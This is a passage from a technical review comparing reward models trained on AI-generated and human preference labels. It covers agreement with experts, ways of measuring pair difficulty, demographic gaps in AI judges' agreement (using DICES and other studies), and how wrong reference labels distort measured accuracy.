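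GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, while *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. On 52 HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that AI graders scored slightly lower than physicians, at 0.667 to 0.674 compared with 0.728. Neither result shows how well the graders do on cases where physicians disagree.

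These graders had an advantage that GPT-4 lacked in the dietetics study, because physicians had already decided what a good answer must mention.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, gives a rough idea of how much a detailed rubric helps an AI judge. The rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts from only 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still consistently rated AI-written work more highly than the experts did. In the Tencent study, ChatGPT's labels for mathematics also improved when it received the correct answers first, though that help was an answer key rather than a rubric.

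In law, how well AI judges agree with experts varies with the model and the question. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 for verdict consistency and 0.45 for factual consistency. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three experts rated the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, came closest to the experts' agreement with one another. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text. Combining judges may also help. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

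The science results are more favorable to AI. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, five domain experts agreed with the AI judges about as often as they agreed with one another. The questions were narrow, such as whether a model's formula matched a known law.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) has the result closest to preference labeling, because it had GPT-5.5 and people with graduate training in computing or AI choose between two research reports. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority of five experts would have matched individuals 72% to 78% of the time, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's, so GPT-5.5's higher agreement doesn't show that it is a better judge than the experts. The study used only ten pairs of reports,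 and the experts agreed so little that the pairs were clearly close as well as requiring expert knowledge.

### Four ways to define a close pair

Researchers measure closeness in several ways, which can sort the same pair differently.

The simplest way to find answers that are close in quality is to look for similar wording. This needs no labels, but similarly worded answers can differ in quality. For example, two medical answers can be identical except for the drug warning.

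Another way to measure difficulty is to collect several human labels per pair and see how much the labelers disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets that allow this and turns the split of votes into a soft label. This measure doesn't depend on the models under test, but it does depend on who votes. If nine out of ten crowd workers choose the fluent but wrong answer to the warfarin question, the pair is counted as easy and gets the wrong label. People may also disagree about a wedding toast only because their tastes differ.

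A third measure is the margin between the two answers' scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by the difference between their AI-assigned ratings. In one easy pair, the prompt tells the model to respond with "OK". The answer that does so scores 10, and the one that offers help instead scores 2. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) computes the margin from a model trained with DPO by comparing how much that training raised the probability of each answer.

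Finally, a researcher can use the AI labeler's own confidence to judge how hard a pair is. A soft label of 0.52 marks a hard pair, and a label of 0.97 marks an easy one.

### Why margins and confidence can be circular

Margins and confidence are convenient for choosing training data. They become misleading when the model that produces them is also the one under test.

If a reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities are accurate, it will be right on only 50% to 60% of the pairs where its margin is below 0.4, so selecting those pairs guarantees that it does badly. A second reward model will usually do better on them because it will be unsure about only some of the same pairs.

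Here is an invented test of 1,000 pairs in which two reward models are equally accurate overall:

| Reward model | 200 pairs with the AI-trained model's smallest margins | Other 800 pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trained | 110 right (55%) | 640 right (80%) | 750 right (75%) |
| Human-trained | 136 right (68%) | 614 right (76.8%) | 750 right (75%) |

A researcher who called the 200 pairs "hard" would report a 13-point gap in favor of the human-trained model. If the researcher had selected pairs by the human-trained model's margins instead, the gap could easily have favored the AI-trained model, because the selection alone can produce a gap.

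Selecting hard pairs by low labeler confidence has the same problem, and it also leaves out confident errors. An AI labeler that misses the drug interaction may prefer the fluent answer with high confidence. That would put the warfarin pair, one of the labeler's worst errors, in the easy slice.

Asking other AI models may not reveal such errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which an automated judge was confident but disagreed with the reference label. Three language models judged the same cases, and at least 96% of their verdicts matched the automated judge's answer. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, but a labeler's confidence is a poor guide to when it will disagree with them.

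*Agent-RewardBench* (2025) uses a less circular method, sorting pairs by difficulty with three small models and then leaving those models out of the comparison. Pairs that were hard for the small models also tended to be hard for the others. Shared blind spots remain a problem, so a comparison of AI and human labels would do better to base difficulty on votes from human experts who didn't supply the reference labels.

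### What happens on close pairs

An early large test found little effect of similarity. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations in 2024, with about 16,000 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. It reports accuracy separately for hard prompts, for similar answers and for pairs where people preferred the shorter answer:

| Judge or reward model | All pairs | Hard prompts | Similar answers | Shorter answer won |
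|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as an AI judge | 67.7% | 68.5% | 67.2% | 52.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an AI judge | 67.3% | 69.3% | 67.1% | 52.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Simple preference for length | 59.8% | 59.7% | 61.3% | 6.1% |

GPT-4o's agreement with ordinary users' votes fell by half a point when the answers were similar and by 15 points when users had preferred the shorter answer. For an AI labeler of that generation, length predicted disagreement far better than whether the question took expert knowledge or the answers were close. The users' votes are too noisy to show whether the AI judges missed anything an expert would have caught.

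The same benchmark has another set of pairs, labeled with an answer key instead of human votes. In each pair, one language model writes both a right and a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 chose the right answer 86% of the time on competition mathematics, 81% on a broad academic test and 63% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored 79%, 77% and 59%. Since the same model wrote both answers in every pair, the drop on GPQA probably has more to do with the science than with similar writing. These figures are from 2024, and current models are much better at such questions. The benchmark didn't test human judges on these pairs, but crowd workers would probably have done little better than guessing on GPQA.

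In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by how sure human annotators were of each choice, rated from 1 to 9 in OpenAI's summarization data. As confidence fell, so did the accuracy of labels from Llama 3.3 70B and of a reward model trained on AI labels. Either worse AI judgments or worse human labels could explain both drops, because an unsure annotator is also more likely to choose wrongly. Without a human-trained reward model on the same pairs, the result doesn't show a gap between AI-trained and human-trained models.

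The team then tested whether the order of training matters. They made easy pairs by prompting a model for one good answer and one bad answer, so these pairs needed no labeler. Hard pairs were two ordinary answers to the same prompt, labeled by the AI. Intermediate pairs combined an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one. With Llama 3 8B, training the reward model from easy to hard pairs produced a policy that beat the starting model on harmlessness 93% of the time. Shuffling the stages lowered this to 86%, and going from hard to easy lowered it to 80%. Helpfulness and summarization followed the same pattern.

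GPT-4o judged those contests, so they don't show what people would prefer. But the pairs and labels were the same in all three versions, so a fair comparison of AI and human labels also has to present the pairs in the same order.

Recent AI labelers still often disagree with people on close pairs, at least outside text. *VA-Judger* (2026), which presents a reward model for video with sound, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 pairs of clips of similar overall quality. Gemini matched human choices on 60% of them, about three standard errors better than guessing. The paper treated this as too unreliable and used human labels for all 9,146 of its hard pairs.

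How bad Gemini's 60% is depends on how often two people would choose the same clip. If they would agree 62% of the time, Gemini is nearly as good as another annotator, but if they would agree 85% of the time, it is missing something that people can see or hear. Human labels made sense either way, because the designers wanted a reward model that represents people's taste. Popular preference is not enough to judge drug advice, which takes a pharmacist's knowledge.

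## Do the two kinds of reward model agree with some groups of people more than others?

Measuring accuracy separately for each group of annotators changes only the reference labels, while the test pairs and the reward model's scores stay the same. The same reward model can therefore be accurate when judged against crowd workers' labels and inaccurate when judged against pharmacists' labels.

Two other kinds of test also compare groups and are easy to confuse with this one. The first varies who appears in the prompt. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reproduces a question in which a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the reader has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The second varies who would be likely to ask the question, such as physicists or economists. A reward model could do equally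 well on every group in either test and still side with the same annotators whenever annotators disagree.

### How a majority label can hide a minority

In a hypothetical example, ten annotators each judge 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair contains a joke about a regional accent. The three annotators from that region always choose the plain answer, and the other seven always choose the joke. If a developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, all 100 labels favor the joke. A reward model that learns those labels perfectly is 100% accurate against the majority and 0% accurate against the three annotators, even though people supplied every label.

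An AI labeler that chose the joke would produce the same 100 labels. The slice gap for people from the region would then be zero, because both reward models would be wrong equally often for them.

Keeping all ten votes has limited benefit. If 70% of the votes favor the joke, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the joke scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other answer. That gap is smaller than it would be with unanimous votes, but the joke still scores higher for every reader, because the reward model gives each answer one score and has no information about who will read it.

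For the same reason, a reward model can't match two groups on a pair where they disagree. Suppose groups A and B choose different answers on a share $d$ of the pairs, and the reward model sides with A on a share $p$ of those. On all other pairs it is right for both groups or wrong for both, so

$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = dp - d(1-p) = d(2p-1)$$

A reward model's accuracy can't differ between two groups by more than $d$, the share of pairs on which the groups disagree. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, the model can be at most five points more accurate for one group than for the other.

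Two reward models can still treat a group quite differently while tying overall. In this invented test of 1,000 pairs, A is the larger group, so its choice is always the majority label:

| Reward model | Right on 800 pairs where A and B agree | Sides with A on 200 pairs where they disagree | Accuracy, A's labels | Accuracy, B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 620 | 130 | 75% | 69% |
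| AI-trained | 590 | 160 | 75% | 63% |

Both models are 75% accurate when scored against the majority label, but the AI-trained one is six percentage points less accurate for group B. Swapping the rows would make the human-trained model the less accurate one, so the arithmetic gives no reason to expect either model in particular to do worse.

### A dataset with over a hundred raters per conversation

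Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 123 people in the United States, who all rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply, and the raters judged its last response. They answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, though some raters turned out to be multiracial.

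The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, about 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Trust and safety experts also labeled the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. An AI labeler that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore be only 66% accurate against the experts. This difference comes from the choice of reference annotators, before anyone divides the crowd by age or race.

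DICES contains ratings of single replies rather than preference pairs, so it tests an AI judge's safety standards better than it tests the judge's choices between two replies.

### GPT-4 compared with 112 raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five language models' ratings of the DICES conversations with those of 112 people. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. The median rater's correlation with that share was 0.51, and GPT-4 was at the 81st percentile of individual raters.

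A developer with one rater per conversation would therefore lose little, on average, by switching to GPT-4. But the average rating from three randomly chosen people had a correlation of 0.72. Noise in the full average can't explain GPT-4's shortfall, because when Movva and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95.

GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given innocuous-sounding advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe that most people rated safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark that people didn't find harmful, such as a flattering stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels might well be more permissive than these raters about advice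 and stricter about stereotypes. A different AI labeler could be stricter about advice. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most regulated advice unsafe.

Movva and colleagues then divided the raters into ten groups by race and gender and correlated GPT-4's ratings with each group's average. To see whether any group stood out, they shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations, which showed the range to expect for random groups of the same size. All ten real correlations fell within the middle 99% of the shuffled ones.

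The ranges were too wide for that result to show that GPT-4 agrees equally with every group. For a group the size of the Latinx women, any value from 0.44 to 0.64 would have counted as normal. The 112 raters are split into ten groups of about 11 people each, so a few unusual raters can move a group's average. An earlier analysis of DICES did find that the groups rate safety differently, with white men more likely to call a conversation safe, but the dataset is too small to show which group GPT-4 matches best.

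Individuals also varied widely within groups. Across all raters, the correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107. Within groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 among Latinx women to 0.132 among Asian men. If race and gender largely determined who agrees with GPT-4, the spread within groups would be consistently smaller than the spread overall.

### Replacing one person at a time

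People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a correlation alone can't show whether an AI can stand in for a human annotator. The Alternative Annotator Test, published in 2025, leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the AI matches the remaining annotators about as well as the missing person did. The AI may fall short by up to 0.10 if the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.20 if they are experts, and it passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in preference data.

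Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a version without that requirement. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, $R_h$, over the whole sample.
3. Replace one of each item's three labels with the AI's and recalculate alpha, giving $R_m$.
4. Add a margin equal to a tenth of the human disagreement: $(R_m - R_h) + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$.
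5. Repeat this 300 times. The AI passes if the result is above zero at the fifth percentile, which means in about 95% of the repetitions.

This is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the AI is worse by less than an agreed margin. The margin is wider when people disagree more, so the AI can do worse on a subjective task and still pass.

Omar and colleagues tested 11 models on DICES, and four passed when the labels came from all 123 raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B. Each model used the prompting method that suited it best, which makes passing somewhat easier. They then reran the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Gemma, a small open model, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

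Their simulations show how a pooled test can miss such failures. When annotators came from a large group and a small one with different views, an AI that followed the large group usually passed, sometimes even when it made slightly more errors than the human annotators. An AI that faithfully followed the small group rarely passed. The majority label in the accent example has the same weakness.

How much weight can the Latinx result bear? All the failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests has more chances to fail one than a model that takes a single test. The groups also set very different standards. Three labels form three pairs, and after the replacement, two of the three pairs include the AI. If the AI uses each rating about as often as people do, the new alpha is roughly $(R_h + 2a)/3$, where $a$ is the AI's chance-corrected agreement with a typical rater. The loss stays within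 the margin when

$$a > R_h - 0.15\,(1 - R_h)$$

The last two columns below apply the margin and this approximation to the published group figures:

| Raters | Number | Human agreement (alpha) | Allowed fall in alpha | Agreement the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 123 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.13 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.082 | 0.06 |
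| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.01 |

In practice an AI needs somewhat more agreement than this, to allow for sampling error. It still needs very little agreement with white raters to pass but much more with Latinx raters, so a model that agreed equally well with both groups could pass for white raters and fail for Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because an AI that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Eight of the 13 groups are below 0.2, so passing in those groups is weak evidence of a good match.

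Rater quality may account for some of the difference. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work. None of those 19 was Latinx, according to the published counts, so careless raters probably lowered the agreement within the other groups and made that level of agreement easier to exceed. This can't be the whole explanation, since Aroyo and colleagues found higher agreement among Latinx raters even after dropping the 19.

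The stricter standard doesn't fully explain the failures either. Black raters agreed with one another almost as much as Latinx raters did, yet both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra passed with Black raters. These models may really match Latinx raters less well. But the test can't show whether another 22 Latinx raters would give the same result, because it resamples conversations, and the same 22 people rated all of them. Shuffling the demographic labels, as Movva and colleagues did, would show how often these models also fail with 22 raters chosen at random.

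### Conflicting results on offensive language

Studies of offensive language have more data, but their conclusions conflict. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. One found that language models agreed most with white annotators and with women. A second used the same dataset and did not find closer agreement with women. A third used a different dataset and found the closest agreement with Asian Americans.

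Alipour and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 219,000 human annotations from five datasets. Most group differences appeared in some datasets and vanished or reversed in others. The models matched women better than men in four datasets, for example, and men better than women in the fifth. Only the difference between white and Black annotators had the same direction everywhere. These are GPT-4o mini's correlations with each group's average rating:

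| Dataset | White annotators | Black annotators | White and Black shares of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 66% and 34% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 81% and 9% |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 62% and 7% |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 79% and 13% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 83% and 4% |

The last column points to a problem, because white annotators are the larger group in every dataset and their average for a given post is usually based on more people and less noisy. In DICES, the average of three raters tracked the overall view much better than a single rater did (0.72 vs. 0.51). An AI that matched individual Black and white annotators equally well would therefore still correlate less with the smaller group's average.

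A second analysis avoids this by checking whether the AI gave the same rating as each annotator, which it did about 60% of the time. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together explained almost none of the variation in agreement (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.015, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Alipour and colleagues then added the difficulty of the post, the annotator's sensitivity to offense compared with others who rated it, the annotator's agreement with their own group, and the rating itself. This raised the pseudo-$R^2$ to 0.213. The AI agreed more often with annotators on easy posts and with annotators who were more sensitive to offense. A group that happened to receive easier posts or include more sensitive people would therefore seem to agree more with the AI.

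A small difference between Black and white annotators remained after these adjustments. If the AI matches a white annotator 60% of the time, the estimates imply that it would match a Black annotator about 57% of the time, all else equal. The gap was similar for Asian annotators, although the comparison of averages had shown no consistent difference for them.

### Telling the AI whom to judge for

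One possible remedy is to tell the AI labeler which group to judge for. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, tested whether a stated profile changes an AI judge's view of a prompt. They took prompts from DICES, added some AI-written ones, and attached a gender, race, age and education level to each. Three models then rated each prompt's risk from 0 to 1 given its profile. GPT-4o's average rating was 0.36 for profiles aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 for those over 40. Its ratings varied less between profiles than those of the two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B.

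Naseem and colleagues treat low variation as a good sign, but their experiment had no human labels to compare with. If older people consider certain prompts riskier, a judge that gives the same rating for every group misses that difference. Ratings that vary by group, however, could reflect a stereotype. Movva and colleagues had checked GPT-4 against real ratings by asking it which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe. Its answers barely correlated with the actual differences, so at least for that model, naming a group would have been a poor substitute for asking its members.

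### Whose opinions do reward models favor?

All of these results concern AI judges. A reward model trained on an AI's labels could lose some of that AI's leanings or inherit others from the language model it was built from, so it needs to be tested separately.

Elle tested seven open reward models on public-opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a softmax turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Elle compared these shares with a group's actual answers and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One of the surveys, OpinionQA, has 493 questions and covers 60 groups of Americans.

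How well a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for Pythia7B. But the groups that matched better were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models matched best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lower. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt didn't reliably improve the match.

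Reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can differ in how closely they match a group in this sense. Suppose two models both prefer "yes" to "no" on some question, one by 0.4 points and the other by 4. They rank the answers the same way, so their pairwise accuracy is identical. But the softmax turns these leads into 60% and 98% for "yes". If 60% of a group said yes, the first model's match is almost perfect and the second's is 0.62.

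This may also partly explain why the reward models rank the groups similarly. A reward model whose scores are close together gives every answer a similar share, which most resembles the answers of a group whose members are divided. Groups whose members strongly agree would then rank low for any such model, whichever answers it scores highest.

The seven models include Beaver, which came from a project on human feedback, and Starling, which came from one on AI feedback. Elle didn't compare the models by the source of their labels, and the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the results whether AI-trained or human-trained models agree more with any particular group.

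### Do unequal average scores mean unequal accuracy?

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, grouped prompts by who would ask them. They collected 2,000 research papers from each of eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract to go with a paper's title, and the answer was the paper's own abstract. They reasoned that expert abstracts are about equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score.

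All eight reward models favored some fields over others, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. Even in the models that varied least between fields, 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages. Most of the models favored similar fields.

These differences don't show that the reward models are less accurate for some fields. Training and pairwise accuracy only compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 points to every answer about physics and none to answers about economics without changing its accuracy in either field, even though its average scores would be very unequal. The extra points would also cancel out of the usual objective for training a policy, because the policy can change its answer but not the user's question.

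A reward model can be less accurate in the field where it gives higher average scores. Suppose it gives a good physics abstract 4.0 and a flawed version 4.2, but gives a good economics abstract 1.0 and a flawed version 0.2. The physics scores are much higher, but the model ranks only the economics pair correctly.

Song and colleagues also reported that the two models with the best RewardBench results were the fairest. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between two fields' average scores, divided by the overall average. Adding a constant to every score changes this ratio. If two fields average 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the overall average, but after adding 10 to every score it is only 9%. The reported values run from about 10% for ArmoRM to 263% for Tulu, and some of that range may reflect where each model's scores are centered. The same paper also compares the differences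 between fields with the variation inside them. By that measure, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the two models reported as fairest, was the second least fair of the eight.

Researchers could use the same abstracts to test accuracy. Those in each field would add an error to a copy of every abstract, such as a conclusion that the results don't support, and colleagues would confirm that the original is better. An AI-trained and a human-trained reward model would then score both versions, which would give a slice gap for each field. Any fixed bonus for physics would cancel out because both versions of a physics abstract would receive it.

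## What if the human labels used as the reference are wrong?

If hurried annotators supply the reference label for the warfarin pair and wrongly mark the fluent answer as better, a reward model that prefers the answer with the warning counts as wrong, and one that repeats their mistake counts as right. Most slice gaps so far were measured against human labels, so any of those gaps could come from bad labels instead of a bad reward model. This is the strongest objection to the hypothesis. How serious it is depends on whether the wrong labels are random or repeat mistakes that one of the reward models also makes.

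### Random errors shrink a gap

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy on a slice, and suppose a share $e$ of the reference labels is flipped at random. The model can match the reference by being right where the label is right, or by being wrong where the label is wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

Two reward models tested on the same slice are scored against the same labels, a fraction $e$ of which are wrong, so the measured accuracy gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. A true gap of 15 points shrinks to 13.5 points when 5% of the labels are wrong and to 6 points when 30% are.

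Random errors therefore can't create a gap, and they can't reverse one unless most of the labels are wrong. But they shrink the measured gap more on prompts where more of the labels are wrong. Suppose an AI-trained model is 15 points worse than a human-trained one on both routine and expert prompts, and 5% of the routine labels and 30% of the expert labels are wrong. The measured gaps will be about 13.5 points on routine prompts and 6 on expert prompts, so the AI-trained model will appear to be weak mainly on routine prompts.

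Errors in the reference labels also lower measured accuracy more than errors in the training labels. Training averages out random errors, but each wrong reference label reverses whether a prediction is scored as correct. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the training labels in HH-RLHF lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The same share of random errors in the reference labels would lower a 75% accurate model's measured accuracy to 70%.

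### Shared errors can reverse it

In this invented slice of 100 pairs, crowd workers supply the reference labels and are wrong on 30 of them:

| Reward model | Agrees with crowd where crowd is right (70 pairs) | Agrees with crowd where crowd is wrong (30 pairs) | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 60 | 20 | 80% | 70% |
| AI-trained | 62 | 8 | 70% | 84% |

The human-trained model gets credit for 20 mistakes it shares with the crowd, and the AI-trained model loses credit for 22 correct choices. A developer would report a 10-point gap in favor of the human-trained model, even though the AI-trained model is 14 points better.

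If $f$ is the share of the wrong labels that a reward model agrees with, its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by $e(2f-1)$. For two models this gives

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + 2e\,(f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})$$

In the table, the extra term is $2 \times 0.30 \times (20/30 - 8/30)$, or 24 points, which turns −14 into +10.

Wrong labels matter for the 2023 Google comparison because the same annotators supplied both the human-trained models' training labels and the reference labels. With a fifth of the reference labels wrong, the 8.2-point gap on helpful dialogue would disappear if the human-trained model repeated the errors about 20 percentage points more often than the AI-trained model. For the 2.4-point gap on harmlessness, a 6-point difference would be enough. Nobody has measured these differences, but they are plausible because a model trained on those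 annotators' labels could learn their habits.

### How many reference labels are wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF and under 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labeled dataset. The errors in HH-RLHF can't be both that common and purely random. If 39% of the labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them, yet the Google team's human-trained models matched 72% and 76%. Either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow patterns that a reward model can learn, the kind of error that can reverse a comparison between reward models.

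When AI and crowd labels disagree, the crowd labels can be the worse ones. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) describes a blind test on the 20 essays where an AI's empathy scores differed most from crowd workers' scores. Three researchers saw both scores without knowing the source of either, and the majority preferred the AI's score for 18 of the essays. The three were co-authors of the paper, and the largest differences probably include the most careless crowd scores, so we can't infer from this result how often the AI's score is better in ordinary disagreements.

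The largest audit of reward-model benchmarks comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 test items and fitted a curve to each item:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's overall ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. The weakest models match the reference label with probability $c$ and the strongest with probability $d$. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, with $d=1$ and with $d=0$. If $d=0$ fits better, stronger models match the label less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the label is wrong. In one item flagged this way, the label favors an answer claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

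The method flagged 5% of items overall, but the share varied widely with how the benchmark's makers had decided which answer was right:

| Test items | Source of the reference label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, multiple choice | Known final answer | under 1% |
| RM-Bench Math, Hard | Known final answer | 3% |
| RewardBench Safety | Manual check | 4% |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then people | 7% |
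| RewardBench 2 Factuality | Agreement between two AI models | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise instruction following | A program that checks the constraint | 21% |
| RM-Bench Chat, Hard | Errors inserted into one of two answers | 32% |

The RM-Bench result casts doubt on the 42.1% that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored on Hard pairs, because the detailed answer is sometimes better than the terse one despite its inserted error. The audit flags about 12% of Hard pairs when the benchmark's four subjects are weighted equally. If all of those labels are wrong and the model was marked wrong on each, its true accuracy would be about 54%, which is still poor but no longer below the 50% expected from guessing.

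Test items chosen because models fail on them are especially likely to have bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found wrong labels on more than a third of the images in a benchmark built that way.

The audit treats a label as suspect when strong AI models disagree with it. If most of those models missed a drug interaction, a pharmacist's correct label would look like an error. Land and Bikel checked the flagged items with GPT-5.4, which weighed the verdicts of other strong models and classified 81% of the items as mislabeled or subjective. They reviewed only the top of the list by hand. Cleaning a test set this way before comparing AI-trained with human-trained models could remove the pairs that the AI labelers get wrong.

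An earlier human check also supported the original labels. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students relabeled 50 RewardBench items that the study's ten best models most often got wrong, and their majority agreed with the original label 98% of the time. The sample is small, and the ten models may have shared real mistakes. Still, disagreement from good models isn't enough to show that a label is wrong.

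### When AI models write the answer key

Some benchmarks don't use human reference labels. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four answers. They discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed, and spot-checked examples. This procedure catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that both share.

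AI models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones would. Even when all nine agreed, they contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time, though Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided.

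The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.59 on this task. If two models each misjudge 20% of answers and their errors are independent, about 6% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. With a correlation of 0.59, about 15% will be. Kohli chose the original RewardBench over RewardBench 2 for a further test because AI-made labels would have made the test circular.

A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels could learn GPT-4o's factual mistakes and then get credit for them on such a test. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each time the GPT-4o-labeled Tulu data gave a factuality score 8.5 to 12.9 points higher than the Skywork data did. If a tenth of the factuality labels are wrong, and the Tulu-trained models repeat those errors 40 percentage points more often than the Skywork-trained models, shared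 errors would account for up to 8 points of that lead.

But sharing a labeler with the benchmark doesn't guarantee a better score. GPT-4o also judged the answers in the Safety domain, and people then checked its judgments. The Tulu-trained models scored lower there for all five starting points.

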